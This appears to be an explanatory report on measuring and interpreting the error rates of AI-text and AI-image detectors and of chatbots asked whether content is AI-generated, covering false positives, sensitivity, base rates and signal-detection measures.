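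An archive gives only the false-positive rate. The admissions researchers could not measure sensitivity, because nobody knows which of the later applicants used AI. To measure it, a tester has to generate items with the AI tools that people in that setting use, including disguise tools if those are likely. When Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages.

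*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) shows that a convenient test of a detector can mislead. To study how often AI search engines cite AI-generated pages, Allaham and Diakopoulos first checked Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public benchmark and 200 AI texts that they had put together. Neither tool made an error. They then ran both tools on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Pangram classed 31% of these as human and GPTZero 30%. Nobody has confirmed that AI wrote all 105 articles, so the true miss rates may be lower. But the websites are much closer to what they meant to study than the benchmark was, and they sensibly treated their final count of AI-generated sources as a minimum.

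### Writers working in a second language

An error rate measured on one group of writers may not hold for another. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven widely used detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and found near-perfect accuracy. They also ran the detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum that students had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these as AI-generated (Times Higher Education, *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’*, 2023). The tools were in effect penalising writers for using a smaller range of words and phrases.

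Testing these detectors only on the American essays would have made them look safe. The two groups of writers also differed in age and had different tasks, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from first language alone. Whatever the cause, a Chinese student whose essay was wrongly flagged could still face an accusation.

The gap is not inevitable. In a 2024 study of detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, Jiang, a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, and colleagues reported accuracy close to 100% and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The team had a large supply of essays from the test they wanted to protect. Few users of a general-purpose detector have comparable data.

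The admissions study also found no evidence that its detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. This is encouraging because the detectors were recent commercial products, but the result may not hold in every classroom. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many language learners. GPTZero's strict label also falsely flagged only about 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT, which left too few errors to reveal a modest difference between groups. Liang and colleagues' 61% is therefore a poor estimate for a current detector, but still a good reason to test second-language writers separately.

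### What no errors in fifteen photos can prove

A local test will often be small, and a good detector may make no errors in it. That doesn't mean its false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* authentic items all come through without a flag is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and to treat anything higher as implausible:

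upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 15 photos the bound is 18%. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of authentic photos still has a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 15 of them. For larger samples the bound is very close to 3/*n*, so 100 items without an error give about 3% and 300 give 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 items and no mistakes. In one large test, Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts, which gives a bound of about 0.03%.

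Suppose the instructor runs 200 old essays through a detector, which is more checking than most instructors will ever do, and gets no flags. The false-positive rate could still be 1.5%. At that rate, if the sensitivity is 95% and one essay in a hundred is AI-generated, only 39% of flags would be right, so most of the flags in this class could be wrong despite the perfect test result.

The 15 photos come from a real test that Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) ran for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, and reported in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*. They collected 15 authentic pictures of the war between the United States and Iran from outlets such as Reuters and the Associated Press, and had AI tools make two altered versions of each. The heavy edits changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike to a picture of a ship.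 The researchers gave all 45 images to five commercial detectors, using the free or cheapest version of each.

| Detector | Authentic photos flagged | Heavily edited photos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

Hive has two figures because NewsGuard's count and percentage don't match. The detectors flagged between 27% and 93% of the lightly edited photos, in which only the lighting was improved and the background blurred. Whether those flags are errors depends on the definition.

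Luck alone would be unlikely to produce six errors for ScamAI and none for Hive or Sightengine. But AI or Not's single error doesn't show that it is worse than Hive, and ScamAI's true error rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. Hive has also failed outside this test. During the same war, X users shared a Hive result that gave a 96.9% probability of AI generation to an authentic video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café. Somebody had apparently applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background.

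ScamAI advertises 95.3% detection accuracy, and AI or Not advertises 98.9%. To explain its errors, ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that the tools generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and added that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. If that is right, the false-positive rate is highest on the photos that people most want to check.

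### Commercial and open detectors for images

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) also tests Hive and Sightengine. It compares 5 commercial detectors, 24 open-source ones and some general-purpose models on the same 79 fake and 21 real images. The researchers chose fakes that are hard to detect, such as face swaps, stills from AI video and real scenes that a phone's AI had edited. The table shows results for all the commercial detectors and four of the open-source ones.

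| Detector | Type | Fakes caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | Commercial | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 25% | 0 of 21 |
| ntire2026_deepfake | Open | 54% | 4 of 21 |
| DRCT | Open | 35% | 2 of 21 |
| dima806_ai_vs_real | Open | 100% | 19 of 21 |
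| DeCLIP | Open | 0% | 0 of 21 |

DeCLIP classified every real image correctly because it called every image real. The dima806 detector caught every fake because it called nearly everything fake, including 19 of the 21 real photographs. Since 79% of the images were fake, its accuracy was still 81%, compared with 45% for Hive. A buyer choosing between the two on accuracy alone would pick dima806.

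The commercial detectors were better on the whole. Deshmukh and colleagues ranked the tools by a score that combines both kinds of error, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. The median was 0.32 for commercial detectors and 0.06 for open ones, though the two groups overlapped a lot. DRCT was better at ranking fakes above real images than its row suggests, but its default threshold was too strict to take advantage of this.

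With 21 real images, each mistake changes the false-positive rate by almost five percentage points, and even a record with no mistakes is consistent with a true rate of up to 13%. The value of a Hive flag is therefore very uncertain. A flag would be conclusive if Hive never flagged real images, but it would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.3 if Hive flagged 13% of them and caught 30% of fakes. Adding Hive's 15 clean results from NewsGuard would lower the upper bound to about 8%, but that bound would apply only to an artificial mix of war photographs and the selfies and casual snapshots that Deshmukh and colleagues used. They call their collection a diagnostic stress test and warn against reading it as an estimate of accuracy in the field. Most of its images are also no more than 256 pixels on the longer side.

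Von Stryk and Keuper tested twelve published academic detectors on a much larger set of real photographs, 9,115 phone photos from the web. One very slow detector scored only 738 of them. The researchers fitted each detector's score threshold for flagging an image twice, first on a set of images from an older generator and then on a 2026 collection with modern AI images. Each time, they chose the threshold at which the detector made its two kinds of error equally often on the fitting set. The table shows six of the twelve.

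| Detector | Phone photos flagged, older threshold | Phone photos flagged, 2026 threshold | Modern AI images caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.2% | 39% | 10% |
| IAPL | 2% | 89% | 14% |
| Effort | 4% | 91% | 8% |
| CLIP-RB | 6% | 43% | 6% |
| CNNDetection | 11% | 17% | 3% |
| RIGID | 98% | 58% | 8% |

UnivFD's false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 39% on the same photographs when only the threshold changed. With the refitted thresholds, the twelve detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the phone photos. Someone who had seen only the results at the older thresholds would have thought several of the detectors were ready for use.

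Von Stryk and Keuper's choice of thresholds explains some of this. If a detector can barely tell real images from AI-generated ones, making its two error rates equal pushes both towards 50%. A user who cared mostly about false accusations would pick a stricter threshold. But the last column shows that when each detector was allowed to flag 5% of the real images in the 2026 collection, even the best of the twelve caught under 14% of the AI-generated ones, which gives its flags a likelihood ratio of less than 3. No threshold can make these detectors work well, and five of them ranked modern AI images as less suspicious than real ones more often than not.

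Von Stryk and Keuper's evidence doesn't support blaming false positives on the neural networks that phone cameras now use to process pictures. When they compared phones that process pictures heavily with phones that hardly do, only two detectors had more false positives on the heavily processed photos, while four had fewer. But they can't rule out this cause for current phones, because almost all the pictures came from older models. In the pool of 935,399 photos from which they drew their sample, only 212 were identifiably from phones released in 2021 or later. The study therefore gives picture editors no false positive rate to rely on for photos from this year's phones.

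### Video, and how quickly the rates age

For video, Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report results for a detector built by their own company, BitMind. On a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, it rated a fake video as more likely to be fake than a real one 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the best commercial detector that earlier researchers had tested. With the threshold set so that only 1% of real videos were flagged, it caught 24% of the fakes. A flag at that threshold is strong evidence that a video is fake, with a likelihood ratio of 24, but the detector misses about three-quarters of fakes. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is far more useful to a newsroom than the 82% figure, and companies seldom publish it for their own products.

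Miyachi and Uys also tested how detectors age by comparing successive versions of their own detector on media from generators that were not covered in the oldest version's training. For images, the oldest version ranked the fake above the real item in 84% of pairs, and the newest did so in 90%. For video, the share rose from 86% to 94%. BitMind sells frequent updating, so it has an interest in this result, but the improvement is unsurprising because new generators leave different traces.

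Sensitivity is therefore likely to go out of date faster than the false-positive rate. The AI passages in Jabarian and Imas's test came from 2024 and 2025 models, which students have since replaced with better ones, while the human passages have not dated in the same way. An instructor with an archive of old essays can rerun them whenever the detector changes version, but needs new AI-generated essays each time students move to a new chatbot.

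## How assistants perform when asked whether content is real

The instructor could also ask an assistant instead of using a detector. In May 2026, somebody accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Anthropic's Claude whether AI had written it, and critics mocked the magazine as naive. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) reply in *Frontier models need only one text* that Granta was "just a few months early". By late 2026 the best assistants judged text about as accurately as a leading commercial detector, so error rates from 2025 are a poor guide to how accurately a current assistant will judge an essay. The evidence on photos and video is older and much less encouraging.

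### What assistants got wrong in 2025 and early 2026

In *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025) tested three assistants in May and June 2025 on the kind of text that computing students hand in. The 25 human texts came from textbooks, research papers and class materials written before 2020. For the AI texts, each assistant answered 25 typical coursework questions, then answered them again with instructions to sound less like an AI by varying its sentences and using colloquialisms. Every assistant judged every text in a new chat.

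| Assistant | Human texts flagged | Ordinary AI texts caught | Disguised AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22 of 25 | 73 of 75 | 47 of 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 of 25 | 72 of 75 | 29 of 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 25 | 75 of 75 | 26 of 75 |

GPT-4 Turbo flagged 88% of the human texts and 97% of the ordinary AI ones, so its flags had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and gave almost no information about who wrote a text. The other two assistants did better, with ratios a little above 3, but an instructor who relied on either would have accused more than a quarter of the honest writers. The sample is small, so Claude's true false-positive rate could be from about 14% to 48%, and Burger and colleagues ran each text only once.

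Some teachers ask a chatbot whether it wrote an essay. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, this question for 2,000 texts written by the same ten models. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. On average, the models were right 82% of the time on short texts and 72% on longer ones. Most of them leaned heavily towards "no". Caution may be part of the reason, since GPT-5's reasoning on one text included the remark that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". That caution is sensible for a chatbot, but it means teachers can't use a "no" as evidence about who wrote the essay.

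Bai and colleagues also asked the models to pick which of the ten had written each text. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

Assistants also did badly with pictures. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed seven chatbots ten authentic news photographs. Every chatbot called at least one of them AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so with six. Sometimes a chatbot accepted a screenshot of a photo but rejected a downloaded copy, or the reverse. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that a "thorough reverse search" had not found it in any reputable outlet. But most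 of these chatbots wrote a description of the picture and searched for that text, which is a very unreliable way to find a particular photo.

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested the opposite error in NewsGuard's *AI Fools Itself*. They made 20 videos of false news claims with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the visible watermark with a free tool. They asked three chatbots two questions about each video, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 38 of 40 tests, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31. These counts include answers in which the chatbot declined to judge, so they overstate how often the chatbots called a fake video real. But the chatbots usually did not decline, and they seldom mentioned that they could not detect AI content. OpenAI's spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not do so.

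With the watermark left in place, Gemini made no mistakes and ChatGPT failed in 7.5% of tests. Grok still failed in 30%, and once mistook the Sora logo for the logo of a broadcaster called "Sora News".

The Tow Center used only real photos and NewsGuard only fake videos, so neither test can show how far to trust a chatbot's verdict. A chatbot that answered "real" to everything would have had a perfect score on the first and failed every time on the second. Full Fact's trial has a similar limitation, because it asked about claims that Full Fact was about to debunk, which gave the assistants few chances to reject something authentic. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, many of them AI-generated images that an assistant called real. The list contains only one clear case of the reverse, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro called footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates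 AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact had published its correction. OpenAI objected that the testers had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image and video files.

All of these tests used models that their developers have since replaced.

### Text in late 2026

Desai and colleagues tested 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, with one prompt and no web access. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) correctly identified who had written the prose 55% of the time; guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 (2025) reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) reached 94%. Vals AI, another model evaluator, had already found in September 2026 that two of the newest assistants were competitive with commercial detectors.

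The table shows results on the 860 documents for five assistants and for Pangram's detector.

| Tool | Human texts flagged | Fully AI texts caught | AI-rewritten or polished human texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0% | 96.5% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.4% | 98.6% | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.4% | 96.5% | 79% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.3% | 95.1% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.4% | 89.5% | 53% |
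| Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 96.5% | not scored |

Assistants still differ widely. At 1% prevalence, only about 6% of DeepSeek's flags would be right. The last column depends heavily on the definition of AI prose, because Desai and colleagues included any text a model had edited, however lightly. In one of their datasets, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram is designed to tolerate some editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on these texts.

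Ten of the models were run on a much larger collection of 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, which include student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be written by humans, Carbon flagged one and Pangram none, a difference far too small to rank the two. If 1% of the essays in a collection were AI-generated and the collection resembled these texts, about 99% of Carbon's flags would be right.

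Desai and colleagues also collected 1,000 news articles published after every model in the test had been released, and Pangram labelled 812 of them human. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812, or about four articles, which is about 50 times the rate on the older texts. At 1% prevalence, that increase would reduce the share of correct flags from 99% to about 66%.

Those four flags may not be errors. Nobody independently checked who wrote the articles, and a model too new for Pangram to recognise may have written some of them, in which case Carbon was right to flag those. The true rate could also be higher than 0.5%, because the 812 articles include only those Pangram labelled human, so any human article that both tools wrongly flagged is missing. The older set excludes web pages with AI-written summaries attached, machine-translated spam and everything not in English, which the researchers removed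 because they could not trust the human label on such texts. An instructor whose students write in Spanish or run their drafts through a translator therefore can't assume a rate of 0.01%.

One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, so both helped to test their own employer's products. The results do little to promote Pangram, though, because a general assistant matched it, and at standard prices GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents compared with Pangram's $376. A bigger worry might be that the models had seen the public datasets in training, so the researchers also tested them on 200 stories that people had published or models had generated after the training cutoffs. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4%.

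The finding that models can't tell which model wrote a text is also out of date, at least for the largest companies. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of texts from eight other developers. It attributed nearly all the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude.

### Skill and response bias

The tests of photos and videos did not show whether the chatbots were unable to tell real from fake, or could tell but leaned too far towards one answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, distinguished between these explanations. They gave 19 models a test that 1,667 adults had already taken. Its 198 portraits were 66 real photographs and two AI versions of each, one by ChatGPT-4o and one by Google's Imagen 3. Each model saw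 four labelled examples and then judged the portraits one at a time.

| Model | AI portraits caught | Real portraits flagged | Skill (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 132 of 132 | 15 of 66 | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 115 of 132 | 1 of 66 | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 127 of 132 | 45 of 66 | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 of 132 | 1 of 66 | 1.11 | +1.45 |

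The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make yes-or-no judgements. Suppose a model gives every portrait an internal score for how artificial it looks. The scores of the real portraits form a bell curve, and those of the AI portraits form another of the same width, centred on a higher score. The model answers "AI" whenever the score is above some cutoff.

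The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the model can only guess. The larger d′ is, the less they overlap. Kim and colleagues call d′ "sensitivity", but the table labels it "skill" to distinguish it from the share of AI-generated items that a tool flags. The criterion, *c*, is the distance of the cutoff from the point halfway between the two centres. If *c* is negative, the cutoff is too close to the real portraits and the model leans towards "AI", while a positive *c* means it leans towards "real".

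Nobody can observe the internal scores, but the shares of AI and real portraits that a model flags are enough to calculate both numbers:

d′ = z(share of AI portraits flagged) − z(share of real portraits flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of AI portraits flagged) + z(share of real portraits flagged)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

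Fable 5 flagged every AI portrait, and z(100%) is infinite. Kim and colleagues therefore apply a standard correction, adding half a flag and half a non-flag to each set of portraits. Fable 5's corrected flag rates are 99.6% for AI portraits (132.5 out of 133) and 23.1% for real ones (15.5 out of 67). The z-values are 2.67 and −0.73, so d′ is about 3.4 and *c* is −0.97. Sol's corrected rates are 86.8% and 2.2%, with z-values of 1.12 and −2.01, so d′ is 3.13 and *c* is +0.44.

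Fable 5 and Sol are therefore about equally good at telling the portraits apart. The plausible ranges for their d′ values overlap widely, and both values exceed the 2.33 of adults in their twenties, the best human age group. They make different mistakes because their cutoffs differ. The model of two bell curves implies that if Fable 5 had flagged real portraits as rarely as Sol did, it would still have caught about 92% of the AI ones. Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick are similarly poor at the task, and they lean in opposite directions even more strongly. People's average criterion was close to zero in every age group, meaning they leaned little in either direction, although their skill fell steeply with age.

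Someone who asks whether a photo is real can't adjust the assistant's threshold for calling it AI-generated, so the assistant's bias toward one verdict matters as much as its ability to tell real photos from generated ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 portraits are AI-generated. Fable 5 would flag all 100 of them, along with about 2,250 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. Sol would flag 87 of the AI-generated portraits and 150 real ones, so about 37% of its flags would be correct.

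Both percentages are rough. Sol's depends on a single error in 66 real portraits, so the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anything from 10% to over 75%. Fable 5's may be a little too low, because its average accuracy rose from 88.6% in the main run to 91.9% when Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with other labelled examples. If it still flagged every AI portrait in those repeats, it also flagged about 16% of the real ones, and 6% of its flags would be right.

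The comparison favors Fable 5 instead when a reader asks only about pictures that already look suspicious. If nine in ten of those are fake, then out of 10,000 portraits Sol would call 985 of the 1,000 real ones real, but also about 1,160 of the 9,000 AI ones. Its "real" verdicts would be right only 46% of the time. Fable 5 missed none of the 132 AI portraits in the test. Even if it missed 2.2% of AI portraits, the highest plausible rate given that result, its "real" verdicts would be right 79% of the time.

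Newer models have replaced both, and the portraits date from July 2025, so today's fakes are probably harder to detect. The image files have been on a public website since August 2025, and some models may have been trained on them.

### A lean that changes with the material

An assistant can lean toward one verdict on portraits and the other on screenshots, so users can't learn to correct for a single fixed lean. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested three assistants on 20,000 images full of writing, such as screenshots, documents and news pages, half of which were real.

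| Assistant | Fake images caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 6.6% |

All three leaned strongly towards "real". Sonnet 4.6 was also in Kim's portrait test, where it caught 90% of the AI portraits and flagged 17% of the real ones. The formulas give almost the same skill on both tests, with a d′ of 2.2 on portraits and 2.3 on images full of text. The criterion moves from about −0.2 to +1.1, which means Sonnet showed little bias either way on portraits but needed far more evidence to call a screenshot fake. The two research teams used different prompts, and Kim's included labelled examples, so the type of image may not explain the whole shift. An instructor or picture editor would face the same uncertainty with their own prompt.

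An assistant's skill can also vary with the type of content. Zhang and colleagues used a single image generator to make both natural scenes and images full of text, and the share of fakes that GPT-5.4 caught was 55.5 percentage points lower for the text-heavy images.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, found an even stronger lean towards "real" on photographs like those people submit in insurance claims and consumer disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They showed four assistants 200 authentic photos and 1,200 AI-generated counterparts. None of the assistants flagged an authentic photo as fake. GPT-5.1 caught 32% of the fakes, the lowest rate, and Gemini 3 Flash caught 58%, the highest. Detection also varied widely by generator. On average, the assistants caught 98% of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 6% of those from Google's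 Gemini 3 Pro Image.

A flag from one of these assistants is strong evidence that a photo is fake. With no false flags in 200 authentic photos, the false-positive rate is unlikely to exceed 1.5%, so even GPT-5.1's flags have a likelihood ratio of at least 21. Its "real" verdicts are very weak evidence, because it also calls about two-thirds of fakes real. A claims handler who initially gives a photo a 50% chance of being fake should still put that chance at about 40% after GPT-5.1 calls it real.

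*LOKI* (2024), an older benchmark, found that GPT-4o tended to call text real but 3D models AI-generated, which suggests that the way a model leans depends on the material. In Burger's test, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo called nearly all human text AI. The two tests used different models and prompts, but anyone who relied on one to predict how "GPT-4" would judge text in the other would have been misled.

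### Stated confidence and stated reasons

An assistant usually gives a confidence level or reasons along with its verdict. It may say that it is 95% sure and point to waxy skin in an image or tidy paragraphs in a text, and readers tend to use this to decide when to believe it.

In 2025, assistants' stated confidence barely indicated whether they were right. Burger and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's confidence averaged 89.9% when it was right and 89.1% when it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 87.8% when right and 87.9% when wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 87.5% when right and 83.5% when wrong, a difference too small to help much with a single essay.

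Tan and colleagues found that higher confidence went with lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it chose 7. The mix of images probably explains part of this. Six in seven were fake, so an assistant that confidently called most of them real would often be wrong with high confidence. When the researchers combined each verdict with its confidence into a single score for how fake an image looked, three of the four assistants ranked a fake above a real photo more often than human participants did. Their answers therefore contained useful information, but a user who read "real, confidence 7" would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The assistants could also answer "unsure", but did so in only 9 of 5,600 cases.

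Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the newer models Kim tested. Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, whereas Llama 4 Maverick's had been 29 points too high. Sol and Fable 5 were also, on average, eight or nine points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Fable 5 still flagged 15 photographs of real people as fake. Also, confidence that matches accuracy in a test where two-thirds of the portraits are fake may not match it where hardly any are.

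The reasons assistants give for their verdicts are harder to evaluate because they are often plausible. Kim and colleagues classified 3,738 one-sentence explanations and found that the most common cue, cited in 49% of them, was skin or surfaces that looked too smooth. Models that mentioned smoothness were right 24 percentage points more often than average on AI portraits, but 78 points less often on real photographs. They tended to mention it when they answered "AI", whether or not the portrait was AI-generated. A user who becomes more certain because the explanation is convincing is therefore mostly counting the verdict twice. The cue still carried some information, since "AI" verdicts that cited smoothness were right about 12 points more often than those that did not.

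GPT-5.1 also used stock phrases when it called images real. In Tan's test, 96% of these explanations made generic claims, such as that no AI artifacts were visible, and mentioned nothing specific to the image.

Desai and colleagues are more positive about explanations of text. Different assistants largely cited the same passages, and the features they mentioned agreed with earlier research on AI writing. But the reason an assistant gives may not be what produced its verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before chatbots existed. When it said this about human ideas that an AI had written up, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, Opus changed no more verdicts than when they reran the same prompt. Opus seems to have used the date to justify mistakes it would have made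 anyway.

### Examples, wording and repeated questions

Kim and colleagues also measured how often a model changed its answer. They ran each model six times with different sets of four labelled examples and kept the instructions the same. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 25.7% of the portraits. Fable 5 did so least often, on 11.4%, while GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper relative of Sol, did so on 36.7%. These changes may not show up in overall accuracy, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. But accuracy can also vary widely, and GPT-5.4's ranged from 64% to 82% depending on the examples.

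Some answers changed even when the prompt did not. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt two weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers and GPT-5.5 changed 9.1%. Changing the examples in the prompt raised these figures to 6.8% and 11.4%. Most of GPT-5.5's inconsistency was therefore random variation, or perhaps the result of an update by the provider, and would have affected a user who never changed the prompt. Someone who asks an assistant about a photo only once can't tell whether its answer is typical.

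Desai and colleagues also found that models were more accurate when asked to list their observations about a text before giving a verdict. The largest gain they describe was in a difficult task, recognising that a person had supplied the ideas for a text that AI wrote. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy about the source of the ideas rose by more than ten percentage points in these cases. Most people who tag Grok under a post, however, ask for the verdict straight away.

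An assistant's verdict may depend on whether it is asked "is this real?" or "is this fake?" *Tinted Frames* (2026) took questions about ordinary pictures that three open models had answered correctly and reworded them as yes-or-no questions with the same meaning. The models got more than 15% of the reworded questions wrong. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), which uses small language models to detect AI text, corrects their scores for the polarity of the prompt and for any prior lean towards one answer. One of its models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had such a lean but little skill at detection. It typically gave texts a score of 0.75 to 0.80 out of 1 for being AI-generated, whether a human or an AI had written them, and ranked human and AI texts little better than chance.

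But none of this measures how wording affects a current assistant. *LOKI* varied its questions to avoid prompting one answer, and most models still leaned strongly towards "real" or "AI", so wording can't be the only cause. NewsGuard came closest to a direct test by asking both questions about every Sora video, but Chomnalez and Marchl published only the combined failure rates. All their videos were also fake, so even if "is this AI-generated?" had produced more correct answers, it wouldn't have been clear whether the chatbots were looking more carefully or just agreeing with the question.

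Testing authentic items as well would help distinguish these explanations. An instructor could ask both questions, in separate chats, about a few dozen old essays and a few dozen written by a current chatbot. If asking "is this AI-generated?" increases the flags on both sets, the wording has shifted the assistant's criterion for flagging essays, so it catches more AI essays but also makes more false accusations. The assistant has become better at telling the two sets apart only if flags increase on the AI essays but not on the old ones.

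## Estimating prevalence and correcting for it when it changes

Even with good error rates for a detector or an assistant, the instructor has to estimate how many of the essays are AI-generated. The tool's flags can provide an estimate if the instructor corrects for its errors, but the estimate applies only to similar essays and can soon go out of date.

Prevalence enters the calculation as the odds before the check. The odds form of Bayes' rule works for clean results as well as for flags:

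odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio of the result

For a clean result, the likelihood ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate), which is the share of AI-generated items the tool misses divided by the share of authentic items it clears. This ratio is below 1 for any useful tool, so a clean result lowers the odds that the item is AI-generated.

### When a low base rate still matters

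Base rates still matter with the best tools of late 2026, even though these tools rarely flag human writing as AI-generated in tests. The table shows the share of flags that are correct for a tool with 97% sensitivity, about what the best tools achieve on fully AI-generated text.

| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | 0.1% prevalence | 1% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
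| 0.01% | 9,700 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 194 | 16% | 66% | 96% |
| 5% | 19 | 2% | 16% | 68% |

When AI-generated items are rare, most flags are right only if the prevalence is higher than roughly the false-positive rate, and many are still wrong if the two rates are close. At 1% prevalence, an instructor can rely on a tool that flags one human essay in 10,000, but if the tool flags one in 200, about a third of the students it flags will have written their own essays.

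It can be hard to know which row applies. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's assistant Gemini 4 Carbon flagged about 0.01% of older human texts, but 0.5% of newly published news articles that Pangram's detector had labelled human.

### Working back from flags to prevalence

Suppose that a detector flags 15% of a large pile of essays. Some of those flags are false, and some AI-generated essays are among the other 85%. The flag rate is the sum of the correct and the false flags:

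flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the prevalence is 0.14 / 0.89, or 15.7%. This is slightly above the flag rate because the AI essays the detector misses outnumber the human essays it wrongly flags. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the prevalence is 0.10 / 0.85, or 11.8%.

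The two estimates differ by only four percentage points, but a flag on a student's essay has about a 94% chance of being right under the first and only a 71% chance under the second.

The formula can give a negative prevalence if the flag rate is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero. It used an AI judge to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. On labelled examples, the judge recognised 87.1% of similar pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. The labelled examples included no pairs of human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs. An instructor who takes a false-positive rate from old homework similarly assumes that it applies to new homework.

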